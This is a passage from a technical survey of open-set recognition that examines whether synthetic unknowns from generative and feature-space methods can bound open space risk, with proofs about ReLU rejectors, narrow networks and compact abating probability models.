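$$\min_G \max_D \; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_G}[\log(1 - D(x))].$$

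Here $P_G$ is the distribution of generated samples, $P_{\text{in}}$ is that of the known data, and $P_\theta$ is the classifier's softmax output. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution over classes, $\mathcal{U}$, and that output. It is zero when all classes get equal probability and grows as the output favours one class. The other two terms are the standard adversarial loss between generator and discriminator, which penalises samples that look unlike the known data. The classifier minimises its ordinary loss plus the same divergence, so it learns to spread probability evenly across the classes for generated samples.

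Lee and colleagues explain why the generated samples should lie on the low-density boundary of the known classes. If the classifier is already undecided everywhere outside the known data, the divergence is near zero for all samples there and doesn't favor any of them. But the discriminator easily spots samples far from the data, so the other terms pull the samples closer. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* also describes the samples as lying on this boundary, and *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) adds that $\beta$ controls how close to it they are.

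The argument relies on the classifier as a substitute for a density model. Lee and colleagues approximate the density of the known data by the exponential of the divergence, so inputs with confident predictions count as common and inputs with uncertain predictions count as rare. In the four-class example, this quantity is about 14 at the class average (1, 1) but about $10^{15}$ at (10, 8), far outside the data. Its lowest value is 1, at the origin, in the middle of the data. With this classifier fixed, a generator that minimised only the divergence would send all its samples to the origin.

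Lee and colleagues wanted samples close to the data because covering the whole space could take too many. In a two-dimensional test with two known classes, they drew 100 negatives from a square with sides of 100 units, and the classifier remained overconfident in areas near the known data. When they drew 100 negatives from a square with sides of 40 units, the classifier was confident only around the known data and undecided in the rest of the larger square. The smaller square had one negative per 16 square units instead of one per 100. They expected that adding enough negatives to the larger square would also have worked, but they thought images might require an almost infinite number. They therefore relied on the intuition that the effect of negatives at the boundary "might propagate" to everything beyond it. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* disputes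 this intuition with its own two-dimensional test.

### The edges of classes in feature space

*VOS* (2022) (virtual outlier synthesis) generates features instead of images. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, a thesis that includes this method, argues that features are easier to generate because they have far fewer dimensions than images. VOS takes the activations just before the logits and models each class $k$ as a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\hat\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ that all classes share. It draws vectors from this distribution and keeps only the improbable ones:

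$$v \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\mu_k, \hat\Sigma) \quad \text{with density} \quad \mathcal{N}(v;\, \hat\mu_k, \hat\Sigma) < \epsilon.$$

Training then separates real features from these outliers by their energy, $-\log \sum_i e^{l_i}$, which is high when all the logits are low.

Even improbable draws stay close to the class. With 128 features, a typical draw lies about 11.3 standard deviations from the mean, accounting for covariance. Only one draw in 10,000 lies farther than about 14.0, which is 24% more. Du chooses $\epsilon$ small enough that the outliers lie near the class boundary, though in many dimensions nearly all draws from this method would lie there anyway.

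The classifier can still be confident at low-density points, however. If the class at (1, 1) is a round Gaussian, the points (0, 0) and (2, 2) are equally improbable under it, but the classifier is completely undecided at (0, 0) and 99.9% confident at (2, 2). VOS can draw outliers on either side of the class, so some of them lie where the classifier is confidently wrong, though only slightly beyond the data.

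Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, raise a related objection to Dream-OOD, a successor of VOS that also samples from low-likelihood regions: nothing ties those regions to the decision boundaries between classes. BOOD looks for these boundaries explicitly. It takes the feature vector $z$ of a training image with label $y$ and repeats the step

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\big),$$

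where $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ its loss, so each step makes the correct label less likely. The number of steps until the prediction changes serves as a measure of the distance to the boundary. Liao and colleagues allow up to 100 steps and select the 5% of features that need the fewest. They push these features across the boundary, continue for $c$ more steps and decode the results into images, 1,000 for each class.

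Where a sample crosses the decision boundary, the classifier is uncertain between two known classes. The extra steps are meant to move the sample further from its original class, but they also move it into the other class's region. With too many steps, BOOD could generate ordinary members of that class and label them "unknown".

### Why the samples stay close

A procedure fitted only to known-class data can draw on little except that data and the classifier's output. A discriminator trained only on birds can judge realism only by resemblance to birds, so it would give a real photograph of a truck a low score. Neal and colleagues note that the standard training objective penalises any image outside the training distribution. Requiring realism is therefore nearly the same as requiring closeness to the known classes, even though an unknown class can look nothing like them.

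Selecting samples for low confidence also protects accuracy on the known classes. If the classifier confidently calls a generated digit a 3, it probably is a 3, and a training set that labelled such images "unknown" would teach the classifier to reject real 3s. The image could also be an unknown that fools the classifier, but the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Discarding all confidently classified samples is the cautious choice. (G-OpenMax is a partial exception, since its filter looks for a prediction that disagrees with the mixture and would keep an image that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class.)

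This caution removes the examples most relevant to open space risk, which are the points the classifier accepts because it favours a known class. A confidence threshold would already reject many of the samples on which the classifier is undecided. Most of the Devanagari characters in the experiment by Dhamija and colleagues were points where the classifier favoured a known class. Synthetic unknowns from between the digits could improve the response to such characters only indirectly, through how the network generalises.

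### Methods that aim for distance or diversity

Not every method fits this pattern. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, deliberately look for places where an ordinary classifier is confidently wrong. They point to the region beyond a class, on the side away from its neighbours, where a classifier trained without outliers has no reason to hesitate. Their method finds the directions in feature space in which the known data vary least and moves away from the class mean $\mu$ along one of them:

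$$z = \mu + \alpha v.$$

The step $\alpha$ is random between two limits, at which the sample is as unusual as the 95th and 99th percentiles of some held-out known data. Unusualness is the squared distance in each direction divided by the variance in that direction. If $v$ has length 1 and the data have variance $\lambda$ along it, a sample with unusualness $q$ has $\alpha = \sqrt{\lambda q}$, so the step is shorter in directions where the data vary less. If the logits barely depend on $v$, the classifier is about as confident at $z$ as at the class mean.

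In a two-dimensional projection of the features, Karzanov and Detyniecki found these outliers on the outer sides of neighbouring classes, whereas the VOS outliers surrounded each class and filled the space between classes. Such projections distort distances, so this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with how the outliers are made. They lie outside the regions of low confidence but close to the data. The upper limit guarantees that they stay close, since about 1% of real examples are more unusual than any of the outliers.

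Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, object that adversarial generators like that of Lee and colleagues fail to cover the whole boundary of the known data. They train a model that describes each digit image with 8 numbers, which define an 8-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space. They get one set of outliers by decoding points from the edge of the region that the training data occupy on this surface. For the other set, they step off the surface at a right angle:

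$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta v(x),$$

where $v(x)$ has length 1 and $\beta$ is a random number between 0.1 and 1. There are at least 776 independent directions to choose from, so these samples are diverse. But each one lies within distance 1 of a training image. If the radius that defines open space is also 1, as in the earlier calculation for digits, none of these samples is in open space at all.

Jang (2021), in *Synthetic Unknown Class Learning for Learning Unknowns*, criticises counterfactual images for ignoring unknowns that are far from the known classes but still fool the classifier. Jang's remedy is diversity. A "student" classifier $S$ has ten extra outputs for ten synthetic unknown classes, and the generator minimises

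$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z))) + \alpha\, H([0, cv],\, S(G(z)))\big],$$

where $cv$ names one of the ten classes and $H$ is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the student's output matches that class. The generator therefore has to produce samples that the student can tell apart by class, and it cannot settle on one kind of image.

However, two parts of the design still keep the samples close. The first term again requires the samples to look realistic. The student also learns only from samples that a second classifier, the "teacher", scores below a confidence threshold, which Jang sets so that 99% of the training data score above it. If the generator produced a distant unknown that the teacher confidently classified as known, this filter would discard it. The method therefore adds variety among images the teacher is unsure about but offers little protection against the failure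 that Jang describes.

Jang also mentions an earlier method by Jang and Kim, which trained a generator to fool the classifier and then trained the classifier on the generated samples. This method does target confident mistakes, but the samples within each round of training resembled each other, so it corrected the classifier in only a few places per round.

Researchers have often tried to make synthetic unknowns harder to distinguish from the known classes. Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, report the complaint that many generated unknowns are too easy to distinguish, and describe a method that addresses this by creating samples at several levels of difficulty. Harder samples usually help the classifier separate known classes from similar unknown ones, but they don't expose it to more of open space.

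### Why a generator's outputs have zero volume

A generator can also reach only a limited part of the image space. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved that when a network built from weighted sums and the usual activation functions has fewer input dimensions than output dimensions, the set of all its possible outputs has zero volume, just as a smooth curve drawn on a sheet of paper covers no area. This applies, for example, to a generator that turns 100 random numbers into colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 values each.

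A counting argument shows why. Let each random number lie between −3 and 3, and suppose that a change in the input moves the output image at most $L$ times as far. Cut the 100-dimensional cube of inputs into $n^{100}$ small cubes. The images from one small cube fit into a ball whose radius is proportional to $1/n$ and whose volume is therefore proportional to $n^{-3072}$. Together, the balls have a volume of at most a constant times

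$$n^{100} \cdot n^{-3072} = n^{-2972},$$

which tends to zero as the small cubes shrink. The limit $L$ is essential. Arjovsky and Bottou note that there are continuous curves, called Peano curves, that fill an entire square, but such curves are so jagged that no finite $L$ applies to them.

A set with zero volume can still come close to every point in a region, just as a curve with no area can pass close to every point on a sheet of paper. Any finite set of training examples has zero volume, whatever its source. Adding a little noise to each pixel would give the set of possible outputs a positive volume while hardly moving the samples. The theorem also doesn't cover VOS, whose random draws have as many dimensions as the feature space.

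The volume near the generator's possible outputs is a more useful quantity. If $L$ is 1,000 and pixels range from 0 to 1, the same counting argument shows that at most about $10^{-2093}$ of the image cube lies within distance 1 of anything the generator can produce. A trillion images drawn uniformly from the cube would cover even less, with under $10^{-3453}$ of the cube within distance 1 of any of them. Uniform sampling covers more only with unlimited samples, because its draws eventually come close to every point in the cube, while the generator's outputs always stay on a thin surface.

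*Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) describes how a powerful discriminator in this situation can mark a tiny region around the generator's possible outputs as fake and learn nothing else about real images. A classifier with a reject class could likewise reject only a tiny region around its synthetic unknowns and accept the space around that region.

### What the samples can reveal about unknown classes

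A better generator might overcome some of these limits, but no generator can compute facts about unknown classes that its inputs do not contain. Let $U$ stand for the truth about which unknown classes will appear and what they look like. Let $D$ be the known-class data and $\varepsilon$ the random noise. The synthetic unknowns are $S = g(D, \varepsilon)$, where $g$ is the procedure that the designer chose. The noise has nothing to do with the unknown classes, so

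$$P(U \mid D, S) = P(U \mid D).$$

Synthetic unknowns are computed from the known data, so they contain no information about the real unknown classes beyond what the known data already contain. This follows from the data processing inequality in information theory, by which no computation on data can increase the information they contain about something else.

Anything else the samples contribute comes from the assumptions the designer built into $g$. Ge and colleagues assume that unknown classes share a subspace with the known ones, and Neal and colleagues assume that they share a latent space. Sun and Dong describe a simpler method that rotates known images by multiples of 90 degrees and labels the results "unknown". Assuming that rotated images are unknown is reasonable for photographs of cars, which are not normally seen upside down, but not for all handwritten digits, because a 6 turned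 upside down is a 9.

Synthetic unknowns can still be useful, since they put an assumption into a form a network can learn from, and the assumption may be true. The argument also does not show that open space risk must be unbounded, because limiting a volume requires no knowledge of the unknown classes.

The argument limits claims about the error rate. Given the same known data and noise, a generator produces the same synthetic unknowns whether the unknown class is at the origin or at (1000, 800). The trained classifier is therefore also the same, so if it rejects one class and accepts the other, its training provided no information about which one would appear.

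The conclusion no longer holds if the generator contains information from outside the known data. BOOD, for example, aligns its features with CLIP, which relates images to text, and decodes them with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Du's thesis describes the same approach in Dream-OOD. CLIP and Stable Diffusion both learned from large collections of other images, so the synthetic unknowns can show objects and textures missing from the known-class data and can carry information about unknown classes.

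However, this gives up part of the open set assumption, because a class treated as unknown in a test may have been common in these models' training data. BOOD still uses the boundary between two known classes to choose which feature to decode, so the pretrained model's outside knowledge determines only what an image at that location looks like.

Outside information can also enter through model selection. Sun and Dong describe OpenGAN, which trains on both real outliers and generated samples and uses a separate set of outliers to choose which version of the model to keep. If a designer used outliers in the same way to select a generator fitted only to known classes, the final system would depend on real outliers even though its training data contained none.

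## The argument that synthetic unknowns leave open space risk unbounded

Limiting open space risk requires no knowledge of the unknown classes, so the case against a guarantee needs its own argument, which has five steps:

1. A procedure fitted to the known-class data makes the synthetic unknowns.
2. The synthetic unknowns therefore stay near the known data.
3. Training constrains the classifier only where it has samples.
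4. The model family contains functions that fit every sample and still accept an infinite volume.
5. Nothing in training excludes those functions.

If all of this holds, training on synthetic unknowns cannot guarantee any finite bound on $R_{\text{near}}$.

Boult and colleagues claim in their 2019 survey that background classes and training on known unknowns leave open space risk unbounded. Extending this claim to generated examples is an inference. Jang comes close to the extended claim, complaining that earlier generators' samples are not diverse enough to cover the unknowns. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar and colleagues admit that they cannot guarantee the behaviour of a reject class trained on samples near the data. Neither Jang nor Vernekar and colleagues say that the risk is unbounded.

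Other papers are more optimistic. Ge and colleagues say their synthetic unknowns give a better balance between open space risk and known space, which could be true even if the risk is unbounded. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls it nearly impossible to bound open space directly, but claims that a margin between the known examples and the negatives bounds it indirectly.

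### Two rejectors with the same training loss

Take the interval from the half-line example and add its mirror image. The known training examples have $|x|$ between 8 and 12, so with $r = 1$ the known data fill the space where $|x|$ is between 7 and 13. The synthetic unknowns have $|x|$ up to 6 or between 14 and 16. Rejector A computes the margin

$$m_A(x) = \big||x|-10\big| - 3$$

and rejects $x$ when the margin is positive. Rejector B uses the same margin up to $|x| = 16$ and $19 - |x|$ from there on.

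| Distance from zero | What is there | Margin of A | Margin of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | synthetic unknowns | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | known examples | −3 | −3 |
| 16 | farthest synthetic unknowns | 3 | 3 |
| 19 | nothing | 6 | 0 |
| 25 | nothing | 12 | −6 |
| 1,000 | nothing | 987 | −981 |

A accepts exactly the space near the known data, so its open space risk is zero. B also accepts everything from 19 outwards in both directions. Inside $[-1000, 1000]$, that adds a length of 1,962 to the 12 near the data, so $R_{\text{near}}$ is 163.5. This ratio grows without limit as the interval grows.

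Any loss computed from the outputs on the training examples is the same for both margins. A penalty on steep slopes would not distinguish them, because both have a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at the corners.

A small ReLU network can represent either rejector. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(t, 0)$,

$$m_A(x) = 7 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-10),$$

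$$m_B(x) = m_A(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-16) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-16).$$

So A needs four hidden units and B needs six. The two extra units output zero on every training example.

The same construction works for any ReLU network with a reject class, in any number of dimensions. Pick a number $M$ larger than the first coordinate of every training example and add a hidden unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - M)$. Carry its value through the later layers, with one more unit in each, and subtract a large multiple of it from the reject logit. The new network has the same outputs as the old one on the entire training set, but it accepts an infinite volume in the direction of increasing $x_1$. The fourth step of the argument therefore holds for ReLU networks with room for a few extra units. (Some other model families exclude rejector B by their form.)

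The counterexample also shows that the indirect bound in *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* fails. That method trains a network to embed inputs, using a loss that keeps known examples and negatives at least a distance $\beta$ apart. It represents each group by a prototype and labels a new input according to the nearer prototype. Suppose the network computes $m_B$ as a one-dimensional embedding. The known examples land between −3 and −1 and the negatives at 1 or above, so every known example is at least 2 away from every negative. But the margin only constrains distances between training examples, so the input 1,000 can still land at −981, where the nearer prototype is the known one.

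The two rejectors show that the samples do not determine which of them the training procedure returns. They do not show that a classifier trained on synthetic unknowns must have infinite risk, since A fits the same samples and has none.

### Real outliers leave the same gap

Synthetic unknowns are not necessarily near the known data just because they are made from it. A program could multiply every known example by 1,000 and label the results "unknown", which would put them far from the known data. Existing samples stay close because their designers either required realism or low confidence or combined known examples.

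However, the counterexample also works when the samples are far from the data, because it only needs a farthest sample, and every finite training set has one. If the farthest sample is at $|x| = M$, with $M$ above 13, rejector A has a margin of $M - 13$ there. A new rejector B can have a margin that starts to fall at that point, so that it accepts everything beyond $2M - 13$. If the samples extend to 16, B accepts everything beyond 19, and if they extend to 1,000, it accepts everything beyond 1,987. Extending the samples moves the accepted region farther away, but its volume stays infinite.

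This applies equally to real outliers. Training uses only the position and label of a negative, so its origin can matter only by affecting where it lies. If someone collected photographs that matched a set of generated images pixel by pixel, training on either set with the same random seed would produce the same classifier.

Vernekar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about negatives taken from a large natural dataset or sampled randomly from the input space. They consider this feasible only if a finite number of samples can approximately represent the entire region outside the known data, which they say is definitely impossible when the input space is all of $\mathbb{R}^d$.

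Real outliers still have advantages over synthetic ones. They can contain information about unknown classes and cover places that a generator fitted to known data would never reach. Geng and colleagues recommend using them when they are available, because choosing a rejection threshold from known classes alone is risky. These are reasons to expect fewer errors, but no finite set of negatives, real or synthetic, can guarantee a bound on risk over an unbounded space. Deriving synthetic unknowns from known classes limits their coverage, but the guarantee would fail even without that limit.

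### How training chooses between functions that fit

Each weight in a network affects the output at many inputs, so correcting the output at one point changes the function elsewhere. The claim that training constrains a classifier only where it has samples is therefore false if taken literally. However, the loss depends only on the outputs at the samples. The architecture, the starting weights and the training algorithm determine everything else about the final function.

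Sometimes these leave rejector B in place. Suppose a network starts with the hidden unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-16)$ and a negative weight from that unit to the margin. The unit outputs zero on every training example, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is also zero. As long as the unit stays inactive on all the examples, plain gradient descent never changes those weights.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks the weights a little at every step, would gradually remove such a unit. More generally, a penalty on the size of the weights favours A over B. A network with one hidden layer can represent A with a sum of squared weights as low as 12, leaving out the constants, but needs at least 20 for B. So the last step of the argument, that nothing in training excludes the bad functions, is too strong, because an ordinary training procedure can favour the good function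 even though the samples do not.

But this preference depends on where the synthetic unknowns are. Suppose the ones between 14 and 16 are removed, leaving only those between the two known clusters, where methods that mix known examples put them. The margin $7 - |x|$ now fits all the remaining data. It needs only two hidden units and a sum of squared weights of 4, so it has a lower penalty than A. But it accepts all $x$ with $|x| \ge 7$, an infinite volume. Preferring simpler functions therefore helps when the synthetic unknowns surround the known data, but can hurt when they leave one side open.

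### Confidence along a ray

For networks that reject by a confidence threshold, a stronger conclusion follows from the theorem of Hein and colleagues on ReLU networks. Take any input $x$ and follow the ray $\beta x$ as $\beta$ grows. The ray crosses each of the network's finitely many convex regions in at most one stretch, so one of these stretches has no end. In that last region the logit of class $k$ is

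$$f_k(\beta x) = \beta\, v_k \cdot x + a_k,$$

where the vector $v_k$ and the number $a_k$ are fixed for the region. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ eventually wins, and its lead over each other class grows in proportion to $\beta$. Softmax turns a growing lead into a confidence that tends to 1.

The exception is a tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same vector $v_k$ in any region. Ties can then occur only on flat surfaces of zero volume, so the result holds for almost every $x$. Hein and colleagues call this assumption very weak. They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the network's output were constant, and they leave open how one could deliberately train a network to violate it.

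Suppose the classifier accepts an input whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.99. Under the theorem's assumption, it accepts every point far enough along almost every ray. As a ball around the data grows, the accepted share of its volume therefore tends to 1 and $R_{\text{near}}$ tends to infinity. This reasoning does not depend on the training set, so unless training produced the exact ties, it applies equally to a network that learned to give equal class probabilities to a million negatives and to one that trained on none.

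The theorem does not settle whether a reject class can bound open space risk. Along almost every ray, the confidence in some class tends to 1, and that class may be the reject class, since it has its own logit. Hein and colleagues remark that a reject option in the classifier obviously won't help. This is correct for a threshold on confidence, but it doesn't follow for a reject class.

### Equal probabilities against a reject class

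Vernekar and colleagues compared the two designs in two dimensions. The known classes were two round Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 1, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). They counted every point more than 3 standard deviations from both centres as unknown. The classifier was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 500 units each.

The first experiment used training negatives placed close to the clusters. Its test unknowns were drawn uniformly from the square spanning −50 to 50 in both coordinates, excluding the two discs that make up the known regions. The discs cover about 0.6% of the square, so the test was almost entirely about open space.

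One classifier learned to give negatives equal probabilities for both known classes, as in the method of Lee and colleagues. It was highly confident on many test points far from the data, so its confidence could not separate known from unknown inputs. The other classifier had a reject class and classified the test unknowns as unknown. Changing the number of hidden units or the input dimension gave similar results. So did using sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, although fewer distant points received high confidence.

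This is evidence against Lee and colleagues' intuition that the effect of negatives at the boundary might spread outwards. The effect didn't spread with equal probabilities, though it did with a reject class, at least as far as the edge of the square.

In the second experiment, the training negatives came from the whole square, as the test unknowns did. Both designs then worked well, and neither was clearly better. But the experiment did not test points outside the square, where the first classifier almost certainly becomes confident again, according to the theorem of Hein and colleagues.

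The reject class succeeded in the first experiment with negatives that the experimenters themselves had placed around the clusters. Vernekar and colleagues also tested whether a generative adversarial network could generate such negatives. Lee and colleagues had shown generated samples that followed the boundary of the known data, but their classifier had already trained on negatives near that boundary, so it contained the information that the generator was supposed to find.

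Vernekar and colleagues trained the generator and the classifier together from the start. After much tuning, the samples were close to the known data but left parts of the boundary uncovered. They also lacked diversity and did not effectively improve the classifier's detection of unknowns. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that this happened because the objective rewards samples on which the classifier is uncertain but doesn't require them to cover the whole boundary. They expect the problem to be worse in higher dimensions.

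Incomplete coverage may also explain a conflicting result from Lee and colleagues, who found a reject class worse than equal probabilities. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that the generated samples in that experiment did not follow the boundary well. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the original image experiments to check.

Their case for the reject class depends on the regions that stretch to infinity. If the reject logit eventually becomes the largest in each of them, only the reject class can have arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. They argue that training might produce this outcome if the negatives follow the boundary well, but they say they "can't theoretically guarantee" it.

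### When a reject class accepts a finite volume

We can turn this idea into an exact condition. Let $f_0$ be the reject logit and $f_1, \dots, f_K$ the logits of the known classes. For a direction $u$, a vector of length 1, define the long-run slope of each logit as

$$s_k(u) = \lim_{\beta \to \infty} \frac{f_k(\beta u)}{\beta}.$$

In a ReLU network, this slope $s_k(u)$ is the logit that the network computes for the input $u$ with all its biases (the constants added to each weighted sum) set to zero. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta t) = \beta\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for positive $\beta$, multiplying the input by $\beta$ and dividing the output by $\beta$ has the same effect as dividing every bias by $\beta$, and the divided biases approach zero as $\beta$ grows.

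The classifier accepts a finite volume if

$$s_0(u) > s_k(u) \quad \text{for every direction } u \text{ and every known class } k.$$

The slopes vary continuously with $u$ and the set of directions is closed and bounded, so there is a smallest gap $\delta > 0$ between the reject slope and the best known slope. Because the network has finitely many regions, the logits differ from their long-run slopes times $\|x\|$ by a limited amount. There is therefore a constant $c$ with

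$$f_0(x) - f_k(x) \ge \delta \|x\| - c.$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $\|x\| > c/\delta$, so the whole acceptance region lies within a distance $c/\delta$ of the origin.

If instead some known class has a larger slope than the reject class in even one direction, by continuity it has a larger slope throughout a narrow cone around that direction. The classifier accepts everything in the cone beyond some distance, which is an infinite volume. If no known class has a larger slope in any direction but the slopes tie in some direction, whether the accepted volume is infinite depends on the biases. For example, with a known logit of 0 and a reject logit of $|x_1| - 3$ in the plane, the slopes tie along the second axis and the classifier accepts an infinite slab. Changing the reject logit to $|x_1| + 1$ leaves the slopes unchanged, but the classifier then accepts nothing.

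For the two rejectors, the margin can be treated as the reject logit, with the known logit set to 0. Without biases, A's network computes $|x|$, which is positive in both directions, while B's computes $-|x|$, so B fails the condition.

The condition may also explain why the two designs of Vernekar and colleagues behaved so differently. With two known classes and equal-probability training, the network stays undecided far from the data only if the two long-run slopes are exactly equal in every direction, and almost any change to the weights breaks that equality. A reject class requires only an inequality, which still holds after small changes to the weights.

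A network that rejects the whole test square could still violate the inequality by accepting a cone that starts at a distance of 100. In the plane, one could check for this by removing the biases and computing the logits around a circle. With 784 pixel values, there are too many directions to scan this way. Synthetic unknowns near the data influence the slopes only indirectly, because the loss depends on both the weights and the biases, while the slopes depend only on the weights.

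The radius $c/\delta$ is finite for each network that satisfies the condition, but $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, so the condition doesn't guarantee a single bound for all such networks. To fix a bound in advance, a training procedure would have to enforce a lower limit on $\delta$ and an upper limit on $c$, and the loss on the synthetic unknowns enforces neither.

### Networks too narrow to enclose a class

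Some networks cannot represent rejector A or anything like it. In *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) proved that if no layer of a network, including the output layer, has more units than the input has dimensions, every connected piece of every class's decision region is unbounded. The result holds for ReLU and all continuous, strictly monotonic activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

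The proof starts from the fact that enclosing a point in $d$ dimensions takes at least $d+1$ flat boundaries. In the plane, for example, two straight lines cannot enclose a point, but three can form a triangle around it. The output layer separates a class from its competitors with one flat boundary per competitor, which is fewer than $d$ in a narrow network. So the set of last-layer activations assigned to the class extends to infinity.

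Beise and colleagues then extend this property back to the input. If the activation function is strictly monotonic and the weights are invertible, the layers map different inputs to different activations, so the decision region cannot have a bounded piece. Small changes to the weights deal with the cases that are not invertible. With ReLU, if a unit is switched off at some input, pushing its weighted sum further below zero does not change the output, which provides a path out of any bounded set.

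If a narrow ReLU network with a reject class assigns any input to a known class, the region it assigns to that class is therefore unbounded. By the earlier argument about flat-sided regions, that region has infinite volume, so the open space risk is infinite whatever negatives the training set contains. For sigmoid networks, the theorem shows only that the region is unbounded. Its sides can curve, so it could taper and have finite volume.

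Whether a network is narrow depends on the size of its input. A fully connected digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 500 units and 11 outputs is narrow. The network of Vernekar and colleagues also had 500 units per layer but only two inputs, so it was wide enough to enclose the clusters. A convolutional network on the same digits is usually wide too. For example, a first layer with 32 filters that keeps the image size has 25,088 outputs.

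Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, gave another proof for ReLU networks with a single output and a threshold. They also showed that if such a network has a single hidden layer with one more unit than the input has dimensions, each decision region has at most one bounded piece for almost all thresholds. In the plane, a network of this kind has three hidden units, so it could not draw separate closed boundaries around the two clusters of Vernekar and colleagues. It could surround both with one closed region, but that region would have to extend across the empty space between them, which is 14 units wide.

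*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) contains a related result for networks in which no layer is wider than the one before it, counting the input as a layer. If the weight matrices have full rank and the activation function is strictly increasing and takes all real values, as leaky ReLU does, every decision region is connected. The region for a known class made of two separate clusters would then include a path between them.

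Making a network wider removes these obstacles without excluding rejector B. Grigsby and Lindsey recall the universal approximation theorem, which says that a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy on a closed and bounded set. A wide enough network can therefore be close to A on such a set, but the theorem does not restrict what the network does outside it.

### Bounded inputs

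All of these infinite volumes require an unbounded input space. A later paper from Boult's laboratory, *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020), argues on this ground that bounded open space risk is an important requirement for classifiers in unbounded spaces but not for deep features. If every input value lies in a fixed range and the network uses finitely many bounded activation functions, every feature lies in some fixed range $[L, U]$. One can then modify any classifier on these features so that it outputs "unknown" outside the box $[L, U]^d$ and is unchanged inside it. The modified classifier accepts a finite volume of feature space, so its open space risk is bounded.

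The proof is sound, but the new classifier makes the same decision as the old one on every input, because no input produces features outside the box. The new classifier would satisfy the requirement even if it accepted every image. The assumption about activation functions is unnecessary, since a ReLU network is continuous and so also has bounded features when its inputs are bounded.

Bounding the inputs makes the risk finite, but it can still be large. If $|x|$ cannot exceed 1,000, rejector B has an $R_{\text{near}}$ of 163.5 while rejector A still has zero, and the synthetic unknowns still do not distinguish them. A sufficiently flexible network could accept everything except a tiny neighbourhood of each synthetic unknown. Unless something else limits how quickly the network's outputs can change, the synthetic unknowns guarantee no useful bound beyond the one the input range already imposes.

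## Decision rules that bound the risk by their form

In the example with two mirrored clusters, rejector B could accept everything beyond 19 because the form of a ReLU network doesn't fix its outputs far from the training data. One solution is to use a decision rule whose form does fix them, which guarantees that the rule accepts only a finite volume, whatever its training samples. Synthetic unknowns may still be useful with such a rule, but the guarantee doesn't depend on them.

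### Scores that fade with distance

Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014) described a family of such rules in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*. In a compact abating probability (CAP) model, the probability that a point belongs to a class decreases as the point moves from the known data towards open space. Geng and colleagues describe the aim as giving a positive label only to sets of finite measure (here, finite volume).

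A score that merely decreases is not quite enough, since one that levels off at 0.5 would pass a threshold of 0.4 everywhere. The score has to fall to zero. Let $D(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example of the class, and suppose that the score $M$ satisfies

$$M(x) \le g(D(x))$$

for some function $g$ that decreases to zero. The classifier accepts $x$ only if $M(x) > \tau$. If $g$ reaches $\tau$ at a distance $\rho$, every accepted point lies within $\rho$ of a training example. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the accepted volume is therefore at most $n V_d\, \rho^d$, where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If $\rho$ is no larger than the radius $r$ that defines open space, the open space risk is zero.

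The single cluster between 8 and 12, with $r = 1$, can be scored by $e^{-D(x)}$. A threshold of 0.1 accepts everything within 2.3 of the data, from 5.7 to 14.3, which gives an $R_{\text{near}}$ of 0.43. Raising the threshold to 0.37 brings the risk to zero.

Softmax destroys this property even when its input scores have it. In the four-class example, $e^{-\text{squared distance}}$ is a CAP score, and any sensible threshold on it would reject (1000, 800), but softmax assigns that point to the class at (1, 1) with near certainty. Bendale and Boult warn in their paper on open world recognition that their theorems do not cover every algorithm that thresholds a class probability, and they give a normalised nearest-mean classifier as an example that fails.

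They extended the result from one CAP model to a weighted sum of several. Suppose there are $\eta$ models with weights between 0 and 1. If the sum exceeds $\tau$, at least one model must exceed $\tau/\eta$, so the accepted region fits inside a union of $\eta$ bounded regions and is itself bounded. However, the lower threshold enlarges each model's region. With scores of the form $e^{-D}$, combining 100 models can raise the largest accepted $D$ for each by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

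### Support vector machines and the sign of the bias

A support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel shows how a guarantee can depend on a single number. Its decision function is

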